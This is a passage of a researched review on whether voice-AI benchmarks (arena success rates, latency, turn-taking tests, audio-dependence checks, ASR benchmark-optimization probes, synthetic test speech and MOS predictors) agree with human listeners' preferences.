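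The announcement's examples exaggerate the conflict between preference and success. It gives both figures for only four systems, and among those Kendall's τ between the two measures is −0.67. Announcements highlight leaders and surprising results, but across all 21 systems on the leaderboard, τ is 0.18. The two measures rank 123 pairs of systems in the same order and 85 in the opposite order.

A later table, in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, drops the pipelines and adds newer models. It gives preference scores and success rates for 25 systems, and τ rises to 0.33. The same Gemini model still leads in preference, now with 1,089 points, but a system can evidently be both reliable and pleasant to talk to. Gemini 3.8 Live is close behind in preference at 1,074 points and has a success rate of 93.2%, while Grok Voice 3.0 leads on success (94.8%) and comes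 fourth in preference.

The same table lists results on three standard tests, so readers can compare each with the callers' choices. The first, Big Bench Audio, has 1,000 puzzles in logic, navigation and counting, read out by synthetic voices. The second simulates customer-service calls, with a language model playing the customer and a program checking whether the airline's or shop's database ends in the right state. The third tests turn-taking.

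| Automatic measure | Systems | Kendall's τ with callers' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Task success in the arena's own calls | 25 | 0.33 |
| Time to first audio (faster counts as better) | 25 | 0.14 |
| Simulated customer service | 22 | 0.13 |
| Spoken reasoning puzzles | 25 | 0.05 |
| Turn-taking and interruptions | 21 | −0.07 |

With this many systems, chance alone would often produce correlations between about −0.3 and 0.3, so only task success shows a detectable relation to satisfaction. In one extreme case, callers ranked Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus last, although it scored 99.2% on the puzzles and 98.4% on turn-taking. Their favourite, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, scored 71.3% and 72.3%.

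Several differences help explain why the benchmark average did so much better in Gan and colleagues' study. Their seven systems ranged from poor to good, and broad averages are good at separating systems across such a range. Most of the arena's systems are capable commercial products, and 17 of the 25 have success rates between 79% and 95%. If one system succeeds 90% of the time and another 85%, both will complete the task in roughly 77% of comparisons, and the caller must choose on other grounds. Preference scores also include the 20 scenarios without a tool task, which the success rate leaves out. The arena's puzzles also have little in common with tasks such as ordering two pizzas, whereas Gan and colleagues' 40 tasks covered question answering, tool use and predicted voice quality.

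### Does a slow answer put people off?

The two projects seem to disagree about delay. Artificial Analysis reported at the arena's launch that preference generally rose as the time to first audio fell, and that the best-liked systems tended to respond quickly. Gan and colleagues found that GPT-4o-audio had the highest satisfaction but also the most complaints about slowness, which appeared in 38.6% of the comments about it. They concluded that people will tolerate delay in exchange for quality.

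Both results are weaker than they sound. In the later table, speed and preference are only weakly related (τ = 0.14), and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its high reasoning setting came third despite having the longest delay of the 25 systems, 2.99 seconds. Leaving it out raises τ only to 0.22. Callers may also have experienced different delays, because Artificial Analysis measures time to first audio on the Big Bench Audio puzzles. A model that reasons at length about a logic puzzle may answer a question about opening hours much sooner.

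The complaint figures are also hard to interpret. Participants had to explain their ratings, and someone with a very good system may have had only its slowness to mention. Ultravox drew fewer complaints about delay (15.3%), but its users had misunderstandings and failed tasks to write about. No system in that study was fast, so the results provide little evidence about the difference between a delay of half a second and one second. The software waited for two seconds of silence before it treated the user's turn as finished and the model began processing. Gan and colleagues chose this set-up to compare the models without the faster streaming services that some companies offer.

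Comparing two systems may also make people less forgiving of delays. A participant who talks with only one system judges its pauses against a general idea of how quickly an assistant should answer. An arena caller has just made the same booking with another system and can notice that one call was slower. If both bookings succeeded, pace may be one of the few differences left. This would explain why delay appears to matter more in the arena, but neither project varied the delay while keeping the replies the same, so neither tested this explanation.

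*TurnNat* (Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of delay using recordings of people talking to each other. In each clip of 20 to 25 seconds, one reply was delayed by 1.2 to 2.0 seconds, with the words and voices unchanged. Three native English speakers compared the original and delayed versions of 30 clips. They found the original more natural in 75.6% of judgements and the delayed version more natural in the rest. On a five-point scale, they rated the original 0.67 points higher. This suggests that listeners usually notice a delay of that size. However, these listeners were overhearing a conversation, and someone waiting for an answer might be less patient.

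The people recorded for *SPEARBench* (2026) took 742 milliseconds on average to answer, and the systems it tested took between 959 and 2,724 milliseconds. Response time depends heavily on where it is measured. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-Live with two pipelines in calls about freight rates. By its own timestamps, GPT-Live began to answer 0.8 seconds after the caller stopped. At the listener's end, the median wait for the substance of the answer was 2.44 seconds, because the audio took about 1.4 seconds to travel through OpenAI's service and back. The pipelines took 2.62 and 3.09 seconds, so the advantage suggested by GPT-Live's timestamps almost disappeared.

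Network delay can also raise a score. *InteractionBench* (2026), which tests the timing of seven voice systems, gave GPT-Live 86% when it measured timing at the user's end and 56% when it used the server's clock. The delay may have made some replies that would have come too early arrive at an acceptable time. Filler speech, such as "Let me check on that," causes a different problem because it ends the silence without bringing the answer any closer. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) counts filler as a first response, but it also reports how often each system uses it.

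### Tests of turn-taking and interruption

A fast response is only useful if the system can tell when the user has finished speaking. Most systems in *SPEARBench* never interrupted, but GPT-Realtime-2 interrupted 23.6% of the time, starting an average of 0.43 seconds before the user finished. Benchmarks that test this skill mostly cover full-duplex systems, which can listen while they speak.

The best known is Full-Duplex-Bench, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025. It plays recorded or synthetic speech to the system and checks whether the system starts talking at the right moments. Its main measure is the takeover rate:

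Takeover rate = samples in which the system takes the turn / all samples

The system should have a low rate of taking the turn when the user pauses to think, and a high rate when the user has finished or has interrupted it. Backchannels, which are short signals such as "mm-hmm", don't count as taking the turn, and the benchmark compares their timing with that of human listeners. A model judge also scores the relevance of the reply after an interruption from 0 to 5. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), which used the benchmark to test a new system, lists 353 samples for pauses, 55 for backchannels, 119 for finished turns and 200 for interruptions.

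Version 1.5 of Full-Duplex-Bench adds cases in which the user says "mm-hmm" while the system is talking, someone else speaks to the user, or a voice is audible in the background. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), an automated examiner holds a multi-turn conversation with the system. Version 3 combines tool use with recordings of people who hesitate and correct themselves.

If these measures captured good conversation, real conversations should score very well on them. In *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, Soltani and Boulianne (2026) built a French version of the original benchmark and tested this on two sets of samples, one from informal Canadian telephone calls and the other from tourists' calls to a human operator who posed as a machine.

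| Informal telephone calls | People | French pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Took the turn during a pause (lower is better) | 19.3% | 12.7% |
| Took the turn after the speaker finished (higher is better) | 77.3% | 30.7% |
| Delay before taking that turn | 0.17 s | 8.25 s |
| Took the turn after an interruption (higher is better) | 86.0% | 95.3% |

A pipeline that took eight seconds to answer still did better than people on two of these measures, one for pauses and one for interruptions. A slow system has an advantage on pauses because it is still silent when the speaker resumes. The pipeline's lead on pauses could also be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the intervals for interruptions only just touch. In the tourist calls, the model judge also rated the pipeline's replies to interruptions higher than the human operator's, 3.47 against 2.83, again with overlapping intervals.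 Soltani and Boulianne conclude that a developer who optimises these scores may not get a more natural conversation.

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, object to the fixed rules themselves. Silence after a rhetorical question is fine, and friends often finish each other's sentences. Their benchmark, TACT, uses 9,728 moments, mostly from recorded conversations. At least three annotators decide what the speaker wanted at each one: an immediate answer, a considered one, no answer, time to go on speaking, or a brief contribution such as a backchannel. A sixth label covers turns that the speaker abandoned. Shamsaie and Modarressi combine these labels with a model judge's and work out, from human recordings, when people respond in each case. In simplified form, the timing score is

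1 − ∫ w(t) · (P(t) − S(t))² dt / ∫ w(t) dt

The time t runs from two seconds before the end of the turn to five seconds after it. P(t) is the share of people who would have started to respond by then. S(t) is 0 until the system starts to respond and 1 afterwards, and w(t) gives more weight to the moments when people usually respond. One second after a direct question, about nine people in ten would have started to answer, so the squared difference between S(t) and P(t) is around 0.8 if the system is still silent. If the speaker had only paused to think, about one person in ten would ever respond, so the squared difference for a silent system is at most 0.01.

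The best of eleven systems scored 0.47 on TACT's overall measure, compared with 0.86 for people. The systems tended to answer equally fast whatever the speaker wanted, and they seldom came in early where a person would have. TACT's results had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with human judgements that Shamsaie and Modarressi had held out, compared with 0.46 for rules like those of Full-Duplex-Bench. This is good evidence that context matters, but TACT is built from annotators' opinions about timing, so some of its advantage was to be expected.

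Zhang and colleagues use no labels. They trained a model on 250 hours of natural conversation to predict who will be speaking over the next two seconds. The model divides those seconds into four intervals and marks each of the two speakers as talking or silent in each interval, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. The score at each moment is worse when the model gave a lower probability to the pattern that followed. A clip's final score is the mean of two averages, one around all the points where someone starts or stops speaking and one around the worst-scoring quarter of those points.

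To test the score, Zhang and colleagues edited 1,000 clips in five ways. They delayed replies, moved them forward into the other person's speech, removed them, inserted turns where nobody had spoken, or added backchannels. The score ranked the original above the edited version in 88.0% of pairs. Listeners, who heard 150 of the pairs, preferred the original in 70.0% of individual judgements and by majority vote in 78.0% of pairs. The 88.0% therefore measures how well the score detects editing, not how well it agrees with listeners, who probably weren't bothered by some of the edits it detected.

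*TurnBench* (2026) compares 14 systems with human labels of where turns end and interruptions begin. The best system, a model that predicts voice activity, found 84.5% of turn endings and 94.5% of interruptions. Labels of when turns end are useful to engineers, but they don't measure whether a caller would enjoy talking to the system.

The closest evidence comes from the arena. Its turn-taking test, which Artificial Analysis adapted from versions 1 and 1.5 of Full-Duplex-Bench, had almost no correlation with callers' preferences (τ = −0.07). This is partly because two Gemini 3.1 systems scored 72.3% and 74.3% on the test but ranked first and third with callers. Without them, τ is still only 0.13. Nearly all the other systems scored between 91% and 99%, which leaves little room to distinguish between them. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with the arena's task success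 rate in its overall index of speech systems.

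## How much of a benchmark score depends on hearing the audio?

An audio model can gain points on a benchmark without using the audio, either because the wording of a question reveals the answer or because the model has learned patterns specific to that test. Developers often take a rising score as evidence that a model hears better, but these gains may not help live users at all. This is one reason benchmark scores can differ from listeners' judgments.

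### Answering without the recording

Many audio benchmarks pair a recording with a written multiple-choice question. One question in MMAU, a benchmark of speech, music and other sounds, is about the source of "the moo sound". A text-only language model can answer "a cow" from the word "moo" alone.

Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, call this text prior, the extent to which a model can solve a benchmark from the written question and general knowledge alone. They tested eight open models on MMAU and two similar benchmarks, MMAR and MMAU-Pro, first with the recordings and then without them. They left the audio out completely instead of substituting silence, because a silent clip can itself change a model's answers. Their measure is

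Text-prior rate = accuracy without audio / accuracy with audio

| Benchmark (multiple-choice questions) | With audio | Without audio | Text-prior rate | Rate after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 60% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 72% | 42% |

The models therefore kept 60% to 72% of their scores without audio, partly because random guessing would get about 25% of the questions right. The last column corrects for this by subtracting chance from both accuracies before dividing, which for MMAU gives (44.6 − 25)/(68.6 − 25) = 0.45. By this measure, the models kept 29% to 45% of their above-chance accuracy.

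Foo and colleagues also tested the text-only models that the eight audio models were built on. These averaged 37.4% on MMAU, less than the audio models scored without audio. Training on audio tasks seems to have made the models better at answering without audio, perhaps because they learned what the answers to such questions usually are.

A simple correction shows how much the recording adds for each model:

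Corrected score = (accuracy with audio − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without)

The corrected score is the improvement from audio divided by the largest improvement possible. Audio Flamingo 3 scores 60.9% on MMAU without the audio and 75.0% with it, so its corrected score is 14.1/39.1, or 36%.

| Model | MMAU with audio | MMAU without audio | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni (instruct) | 77.4% | 56.6% | 48% |
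| Qwen3-Omni (thinking) | 76.2% | 55.8% | 46% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 75.0% | 60.9% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 74.8% | 48.7% | 51% |
| DeSTA-2.5 | 65.2% | 28.1% | 52% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.9% | 38.3% | 41% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.4% | 29.0% | 44% |
| Voxtral Mini | 55.9% | 39.6% | 27% |

The correction changes the ranking considerably. DeSTA-2.5 moves from fifth to first, Audio Flamingo 3 drops from third to seventh, and Kendall's τ between the two rankings is only 0.29. But the corrected ranking isn't a better guide to overall quality, because it excludes knowledge a model can use without audio and raises the rank of models that decline to guess when the recording is missing.

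Questions about speech depend on the recording more than most other questions do. Without audio, accuracy on speech questions fell by 25 to 28 percentage points across the three benchmarks. Accuracy fell by only 2.9 points on MMAU-Pro's questions about other sounds, and the models did slightly better without the recording on that benchmark's open-ended questions (67.9% against 66.0%). Some newer benchmarks publish their own no-audio baselines. *MedMosaic* (2026), which uses medical recordings, reports a substantial drop without audio for all three models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

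### How much of the recording matters

Foo and colleagues use the term audio reliance for how much a model's performance depends on the sound. To measure it, they cut each clip into two to five equal pieces and asked the same question about each piece separately. On MMAU, average accuracy on half a clip was 86% of full-clip accuracy for speech, 94% for other sounds and 98% for music.

A model answered 22% to 30% of each benchmark's questions correctly with the recording and incorrectly without it. Only 3.0% to 4.2% of those questions, or about 1% of all questions, needed the whole clip, meaning that the model failed when given each piece separately.

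The 3.0% to 4.2% figure is probably too low, because a single correct answer on any piece was enough to count a question as solvable from a fragment. A model guessing independently among four options on five pieces would be right at least once 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). Real models don't guess independently, but some of these successes must be luck. Still, the high accuracy on half-clips suggests that the benchmarks seldom require a model to connect distant parts of a recording. A model has to do this when a user in a ten-minute conversation refers back to something said at the start.

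### Four checks on speech-recognition tests

A transcription test has no written question to give the answer away, but a model can still learn how a particular test's transcripts are written. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) describes four checks for this and reports preliminary results for 11 open speech-recognition models. Most failed at least one check, and different models failed different checks. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller results. Both papers come from Hume AI, which sells voice models and promotes its own private tests, so it has an interest in showing that public leaderboards are unreliable.

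The first check tests whether models repeat mistakes in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, gives an example in which a speaker audibly says "Thank you, Mr President" but the reference transcript leaves out "Thank you". A model that correctly includes those words is given two errors. Six of the 11 models also left them out.

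To find more such mistakes, Lebryk and colleagues looked for places where four accurate models all disagreed with the reference in the same way. Human annotators had also marked 93% of a sample of these places. Six models repeated between 18% and 30% of the mistakes, while the other five repeated less than 10%. The six also had the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli, 5.4% to 5.8%. Four of the other five had helped to identify the mistakes, which might have biased the comparison. But the same six also repeated more of the mistakes that human annotators had marked, 38% to 52% compared with 7% to 19% for the other five.

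The second check silences a word in the recording and tests whether the model writes it anyway. Lebryk and colleagues silenced numbers, because these are hard to guess from the rest of the sentence. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the best models recovered around 40% of the silenced numbers. Some of this could be good guessing, so they also tested new recordings by people who had only recently begun to narrate audiobooks. Several models recovered fewer numbers from the new recordings, which suggests that familiarity with the LibriSpeech recordings had helped them.

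The third check looks at spelling. VoxPopuli's transcripts use "Mr" and LibriSpeech's use "Mister", although the two sound identical. For each model, Lebryk and colleagues calculated how often it matched the expected spelling on each dataset and took the lower of the two rates. A model that always writes "Mr" scores 0, and one that picks at random scores at most about 50%. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50%, so they evidently used something in the audio to tell the datasets apart. Eight exceeded 50% on a similar test of "anyone" and "any one" within LibriSpeech.

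Matching a test's spelling doesn't necessarily improve a model's score. The Open ASR Leaderboard, for example, removes punctuation and converts words to American spelling before it counts errors, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*. So the spelling check is better evidence that a model recognises a test than that its score is too high.

The fourth check has a synthesiser read the correct transcript aloud, once in a copy of the original speaker's voice and once in a generic voice. If the model repeats the reference's mistake only for the copied voice, something in the sound of that voice triggers it. In the "Thank you, Mr President" example, five models still dropped the words with the copied voice, and none did with the generic one. The pattern was less clear beyond this example, but many models repeated fewer mistakes with generic voices.

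Lebryk and colleagues collected new recordings of parliamentary speeches from June 2026, after all the models' training had ended, and found similar mistakes in the official transcripts. On the benchmark's recordings, the six high-scoring models repeated an average of 22% of the mistakes and the other five repeated 5%. On the new recordings, the averages were about 15% and 11%, so most of the difference between the two groups was specific to the benchmark.

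This can make the benchmark rank a worse transcriber above a better one. In several models, Lebryk and colleagues found and removed a pattern of internal activity associated with VoxPopuli recordings. The models then followed the audio more often. Their word error rate rose when measured against the published transcripts but fell by 25% to 40% against the corrected ones.

It is unclear how the models acquired these habits. About 40% of the speakers in VoxPopuli's test set also appear in its published training set, but models repeated mistakes no more often for those speakers than for others. Memorised text doesn't seem to explain much either. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) found nearly two thirds of LibriSpeech's evaluation sentences in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They trained language models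 with and without books containing such sentences, then built speech recognisers on them. Exposure raised the probabilities that the recognisers assigned to the sentences but changed error rates only slightly. The error rate fell from 3.94% to 3.50% on one set of exposed sentences and rose from 6.85% to 6.97% on another.

Hume's commercial interest is a reason for caution, but the company has published its scripts, so others can repeat the work. Hugging Face has also added the checks for wrong references and spelling to its leaderboard.

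### Synthetic voices in place of real speakers

Many benchmarks, such as Big Bench Audio with its spoken reasoning puzzles, use synthetic speech because recording people is expensive. Synthetic speech can avoid sounding like a familiar older benchmark, but it may leave out what makes real speakers hard to understand.

Synthetic speech can work well in place of human recordings when only the words matter and people read them clearly. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) had three people record 100 arithmetic problems and compared the recordings with synthetic versions. GPT-4o-mini-audio answered 95% of the synthetic questions correctly and an average of 95.7% of the human ones. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 47% and 49%.

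Less tidy speech lowers scores. *VoxMind* (2026) introduces a spoken assistant that uses software tools, and tests it on 150 recorded requests and on synthetic versions of the same text. On two measures of accuracy, the assistant scored 86.0% and 60.7% with real speech, and 93.3% and 67.3% with synthetic speech. Sixty of the real recordings contained deliberate stutters, hesitation or background noise, so the difference reflects those conditions as well as the switch from synthetic to human voices.

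A benchmark can still rank models correctly if all their scores shift by similar amounts. *SCENEBench* (2026), a test of audio understanding, found that accuracy differed between synthetic and human recordings but the models' overall order was largely the same.

*Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) measured this more precisely for Turkish speech recognition. The team made synthetic versions of 507 real recordings and calculated how many real recordings would estimate a recogniser's error rate as accurately as each synthetic set. For example, if the error rate is 20% on all the real recordings and 14% on the synthetic set, the synthetic set is off by six points. If random samples of nine real recordings are also off by six points on average, the synthetic set is as accurate as nine real recordings.

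Speech in a stock voice from one synthesiser was equivalent to about nine real recordings by this measure. The best synthetic set copied each speaker's voice and added the background noise and other acoustic properties of the original recording. It was equivalent to 122 real recordings when Tuncer and colleagues used six recognisers and 70 when they used 19. The estimate of 122 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 49 to 239.

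Synthetic speech reproduced the rankings of recognisers much better than their error rates. When Tuncer and colleagues ranked six recognisers, every synthetic set they tested them on gave the same order as the real recordings. With 19 recognisers, Kendall's τ between the synthetic and real rankings was between 0.78 and 0.95. On a second collection of recordings, with one synthesiser and six recognisers, it was between 0.73 and 0.87. Synthetic speech was less reliable for identifying difficult sentences. The correlation between error rates on the real and synthetic versions of each sentence was 0.38 for the stock voice and at most 0.65 for any voice.

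These results support using synthetic speech to compare recognisers, but not to estimate how often one will fail with real users. They also concern sentences read aloud, and don't show whether a synthetic angry or frightened voice is a fair test of how a system responds to an angry or frightened person.

### Can a test that needs no listening still predict preferences?

A model that can answer questions about audio from general knowledge, such as that cows moo, may also write better answers, and people reward good answers whatever the model can hear. On Talk Arena, most requests depended only on their words, as did the questions in the one benchmark with a believable link to votes. So although Foo and colleagues' results show that a high score on text-solvable questions is poor evidence of hearing, they don't show that such questions are useless for predicting preference. Foo and colleagues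 collected no votes, so we don't know whether their benchmarks would predict preference better or worse without those questions.

A model can answer the question about the moo without the recording. It can't answer a spoken question about galaxies that way, because the question itself is in the audio, but a transcript would work just as well. For spoken requests, the useful comparison is between a system's scores with the audio and with the transcript.

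Ayllon and colleagues tested 15 speech-to-speech systems, including pipelines, with audio and with transcripts, and had people rate the replies. They used scenarios in which tone should matter, such as a caller who says "yes" but sounds reluctant. Across nine naturalistic scenarios, four systems did better with audio than with a transcript, ten did worse and one did equally well. Across ten scripted scenarios, ten systems did better with audio and five did worse. Nine of the 15 systems did better with audio in one set and worse in the other, so most of these differences may be noise.

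If most current systems gain little from a caller's tone, a benchmark of text ability could predict fairly well which ones people choose, even when tone matters. Such a benchmark would become less useful as systems learned to respond to tone. GPT-Realtime-2 may be an early example. Its ratings were 0.17 points higher with audio in both sets of scenarios, and a benchmark that can be solved from text alone could not detect that advantage.

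## Do automatic speech-quality scores match how natural a voice sounds?

Automatic scores agree well with listeners when the voices range from bad to good and resemble the ones the scoring network was trained on. Agreement is often weak for modern synthetic voices, and in one test on whole conversations the correlations were slightly negative.

### How the networks learn

Benchmarks usually estimate quality with a MOS predictor, a neural network such as UTMOS or NISQA that learns from clips people have already rated. The target for each clip is the average of its listeners' ratings. The network converts the sound into numerical features and reduces these to a single score. Training adjusts the network to make the mean squared error as small as possible:

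Error = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of clips, pᵢ is the predicted score for clip i, and yᵢ is the listeners' average rating of it. If five listeners rate a clip 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, yᵢ is 3.2, and a prediction of 3.8 adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the sum.

The designs differ mainly in their features. *Conversational Speech Naturalness Predictor* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) describes two that benchmarks often use. NISQA estimates noisiness, coloration, discontinuity and loudness as well as overall quality. UTMOSv2 combines a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time, with features from a network already trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech.

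This procedure doesn't define naturalness, so the network can use any audible property that goes with high ratings in its training clips. If only the bad voices in those clips buzz, the absence of buzzing will predict a high rating, but it won't help distinguish between voices when none of them buzz.

### When all the voices are good

Since 2022, the VoiceMOS Challenge, a competition in predicting listeners' ratings, has tested how well predictors work on new material. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the first two rounds. In 2022 the best entries reached a correlation with listeners' ratings of 0.939 on English clips from 187 systems, and 0.979 on Mandarin clips, for which entrants had a few rated examples. In 2023 entrants had no rated clips from the test material, which included French speech and converted singing. Accuracy fell, and most teams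 couldn't do well on every part with the same model. Predicting ratings in a new language therefore seems manageable with a few rated clips in that language, and much harder without them.

In the 2024 round, new listeners rated the same clips from the best of the 187 English systems, without hearing the weaker systems for comparison. The table gives system-level Spearman correlations.

| Predictor | Top 25% (46 systems) | Top 12% (23 systems) |
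|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.745 | 0.609 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.940 | 0.788 |
| Best entry | 0.943 | 0.952 |

Most predictors did worse as the range of quality narrowed, because removing the bad systems removes the easy comparisons. The baseline's scores for systems in the top 25% were also typically off by about a point, probably because listeners who hear only good voices still spread their ratings over the scale. The best entry shows that a predictor can still do well on a narrow range. However, entrants could train on earlier ratings of the same clips, which a developer with a new voice wouldn't have.

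Predicting which of two clips listeners will prefer is harder still. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a track with six programs that clean up noisy recordings. The highest Spearman correlation any entry achieved with listeners was 0.779 for ratings of single clips and 0.487 for comparisons between two cleaned versions of the same recording. A likely reason is that ratings of single clips partly reflect how noisy the original was, which is easy to detect but is the same for both versions in a comparison. Predictors also picked the wrong version more often when listeners heard little difference.

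The best entry on emotional synthetic speech in the same round reached 0.758 for the naturalness of single clips. Its developers could train it on 12,746 rated clips from the same collection. Most benchmarks instead apply an existing predictor, without further training, to voices that were not in its training data.

### Tests on modern synthetic voices

In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) tested that practice on 20 open speech synthesisers released between 2022 and 2024. Each synthesiser imitated a speaker from one recording and read out something else that speaker had said. The speakers came from clean audiobooks, noisy audiobooks, YouTube videos and children's lessons with a virtual tutor. Two hundred native English speakers from the United Kingdom and the United States gave more than 11,000 ratings. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each automatic measure and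 the systems' mean opinion scores for naturalness.

| Automatic measure | Clean audiobooks | Noisy audiobooks | YouTube | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| NISQA | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.32 | −0.29 |
| DNSMOS | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| SQUIM | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Similarity to the real speaker (X-vector) | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
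| TTSDS2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

With 20 systems, chance often produces correlations between about −0.45 and 0.45. NISQA's negative correlations could therefore be due to chance and don't show that listeners prefer the voices it scores badly, but they are no reason to trust its ranking. UTMOS was moderately useful for audiobooks and useless for the other two sources. NISQA does better on damaged speech. In the *ICASSP 2023 Speech Signal Improvement Challenge* (2023), where programs repaired damaged recordings, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with listeners' overall ratings of the programs.

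The last row is Minixhofer and colleagues' own measure, which doesn't learn from ratings at all. It compares a whole set of synthetic clips with a set of real ones on properties such as pitch, speaking rate and speaker identity. For each property it calculates how far the synthetic values are, as a distribution, from those of real speech (R) and from those of the nearest kind of artificial noise (N):

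Score = 100 × N / (R + N)

A system with R = 2 and N = 18 would score 90. The final score is the average of the scores for each property. Minixhofer and colleagues chose the properties before they looked at any correlation with listeners, which makes the result more credible, though the highest correlation is still only 0.75. The measure also needs suitable real speech to compare against. This is easy to find when the task is to imitate a known speaker, but it is less clear what speech to use for an assistant with an invented voice.

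All these figures describe rankings of systems, but *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared individual pairs of clips. Sixty-nine paid annotators in China judged 99,000 pairs of clips from six synthesisers, in Chinese, English or a mixture of the two. Two annotators judged each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed. Everyone who judged a given pair gave the same verdict on only 51.5% of the pairs, even with the answers reduced to "first", "second" or "tie".

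The test set consists of 1,000 pairs of clips in which the annotators unanimously preferred the same clip, so it leaves out pairs that people found hard to judge. UTMOS picked the preferred clip in 53.7% of pairs, barely better than chance, and DNSMOS in 57.9%. Choosing the clip with fewer transcription errors also gave 57.9%, but this method was at a disadvantage because *SpeechJudge* had excluded pairs with a large difference in word error rate, to stop intelligibility from deciding the preference. The best general-purpose audio model reached 69.1%, and a model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on their own annotations reached 77.2%. That model's mistakes included pairs in which one clip was clean but robotic and the other lively but slightly noisy.

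That trained judge did much worse on newer voices. In *REAL*, Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested it on 400 Chinese pairs from its own benchmark, and it agreed with people on 83.0%. They also made 207 new pairs with four strong recent synthesisers, had ten people judge each pair, and kept only those on which at least seven agreed. On these pairs, the judge's agreement with people fell to 58.5%. The clips in the new pairs were harder to tell apart and came from systems the judge had not trained on, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop. Counting transcription errors could not have helped, since transcripts of the new clips had only 1.27% of their characters wrong.

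Song and colleagues' judge matched people's choices on 65.4% of the new pairs, yet it ranked the four synthesisers in the same order as people did, presumably because many of its mistakes cancelled out. But a random ordering of four systems would match one time in 24. Averaging also can't remove a consistent bias, such as scoring clean but lifeless speech too highly. The scores behind the low correlations in *TTSDS2* were already averaged over many clips.

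### Can listeners tell the voice from a person?

For seven of the 20 systems in *TTSDS2*, developers had reported from their own listening tests that their synthetic voices matched or beat real speech. When the same listeners rated all the systems, real recordings averaged 3.70 and the best system averaged 3.41.

In *Audio Turing Test*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 857 native Chinese speakers to label clips from 20 synthetic voices as "human", "unclear" or "machine". These labels count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and a voice's human-likeness score is its average. Wang and colleagues also included real recordings and deliberately flawed synthetic clips so they could discard answers from inattentive listeners. Seed-TTS scored highest of the five families of voices, at about 0.4, and GPT-4o's Chinese voices scored 0.13. Listeners commented on abrupt intonation, word-by-word delivery and emotion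 that was flat or didn't fit the sentence.

Wang and colleagues also trained an audio model, Auto-ATT, to predict these labels. They report a "Kendall distance" of 0.3316 between its ranking of the 20 voices and the listeners'. This figure measures disagreement, so lower is better:

Kendall distance = pairs in opposite order / all pairs

Twenty voices make 190 pairs, so a distance of 0.3316 means the model put 63 pairs in the wrong order. Kendall's τ is one minus twice the distance, or 0.34. That is modest, although Wang and colleagues call the two rankings highly aligned. Before training, the same model got 66 pairs wrong, so training corrected a net three. The distance and τ are nearly equal here only because the distance is close to one third. A distance of 0.10 would mean a τ of 0.80.

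Auto-ATT separated the real recordings from the deliberately flawed clips far better than UTMOSv2 did, with an F1 score of 0.92 compared with 0.14. But that comparison depends on a fixed cut-off of 0.5. A predictor that scores almost everything below the cut-off will fail this test even if it scores the real recordings highest.

### One score, several rankings

Listeners' rankings change with the quality they are asked about. Ayllon and colleagues' benchmark includes 785,679 human ratings of 31 speech-synthesis configurations, grouped into seven qualities. They report different top-ranked configurations for almost every quality. The scores below come from different questions, so they are comparable only within a row.

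| What listeners rated | Leading configuration | Average (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting and fit to a role | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 3.97 |
| Expressiveness | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 3.64 |
| Reliability with names, numbers and codes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.89 |
| Keeping the same voice under stress | Fish Audio S2 and Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 3.53 |
| Stability when switching language | Inworld TTS-1 Max | 3.55 |
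| Stability over long passages | Kokoro-82M | 3.54 |
| Acoustic quality | Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 3.37 |

Some of the leads are too small to matter. For example, the top four configurations for long passages are within 0.04 points of one another. The differences between categories are clearer. Three Gemini configurations are in the top five for expressiveness, but none is in the top five for acoustic quality. Acoustic quality includes ratings of naturalness and is the closest of the seven categories to what a MOS predictor estimates. No configuration is in the top five for all seven.

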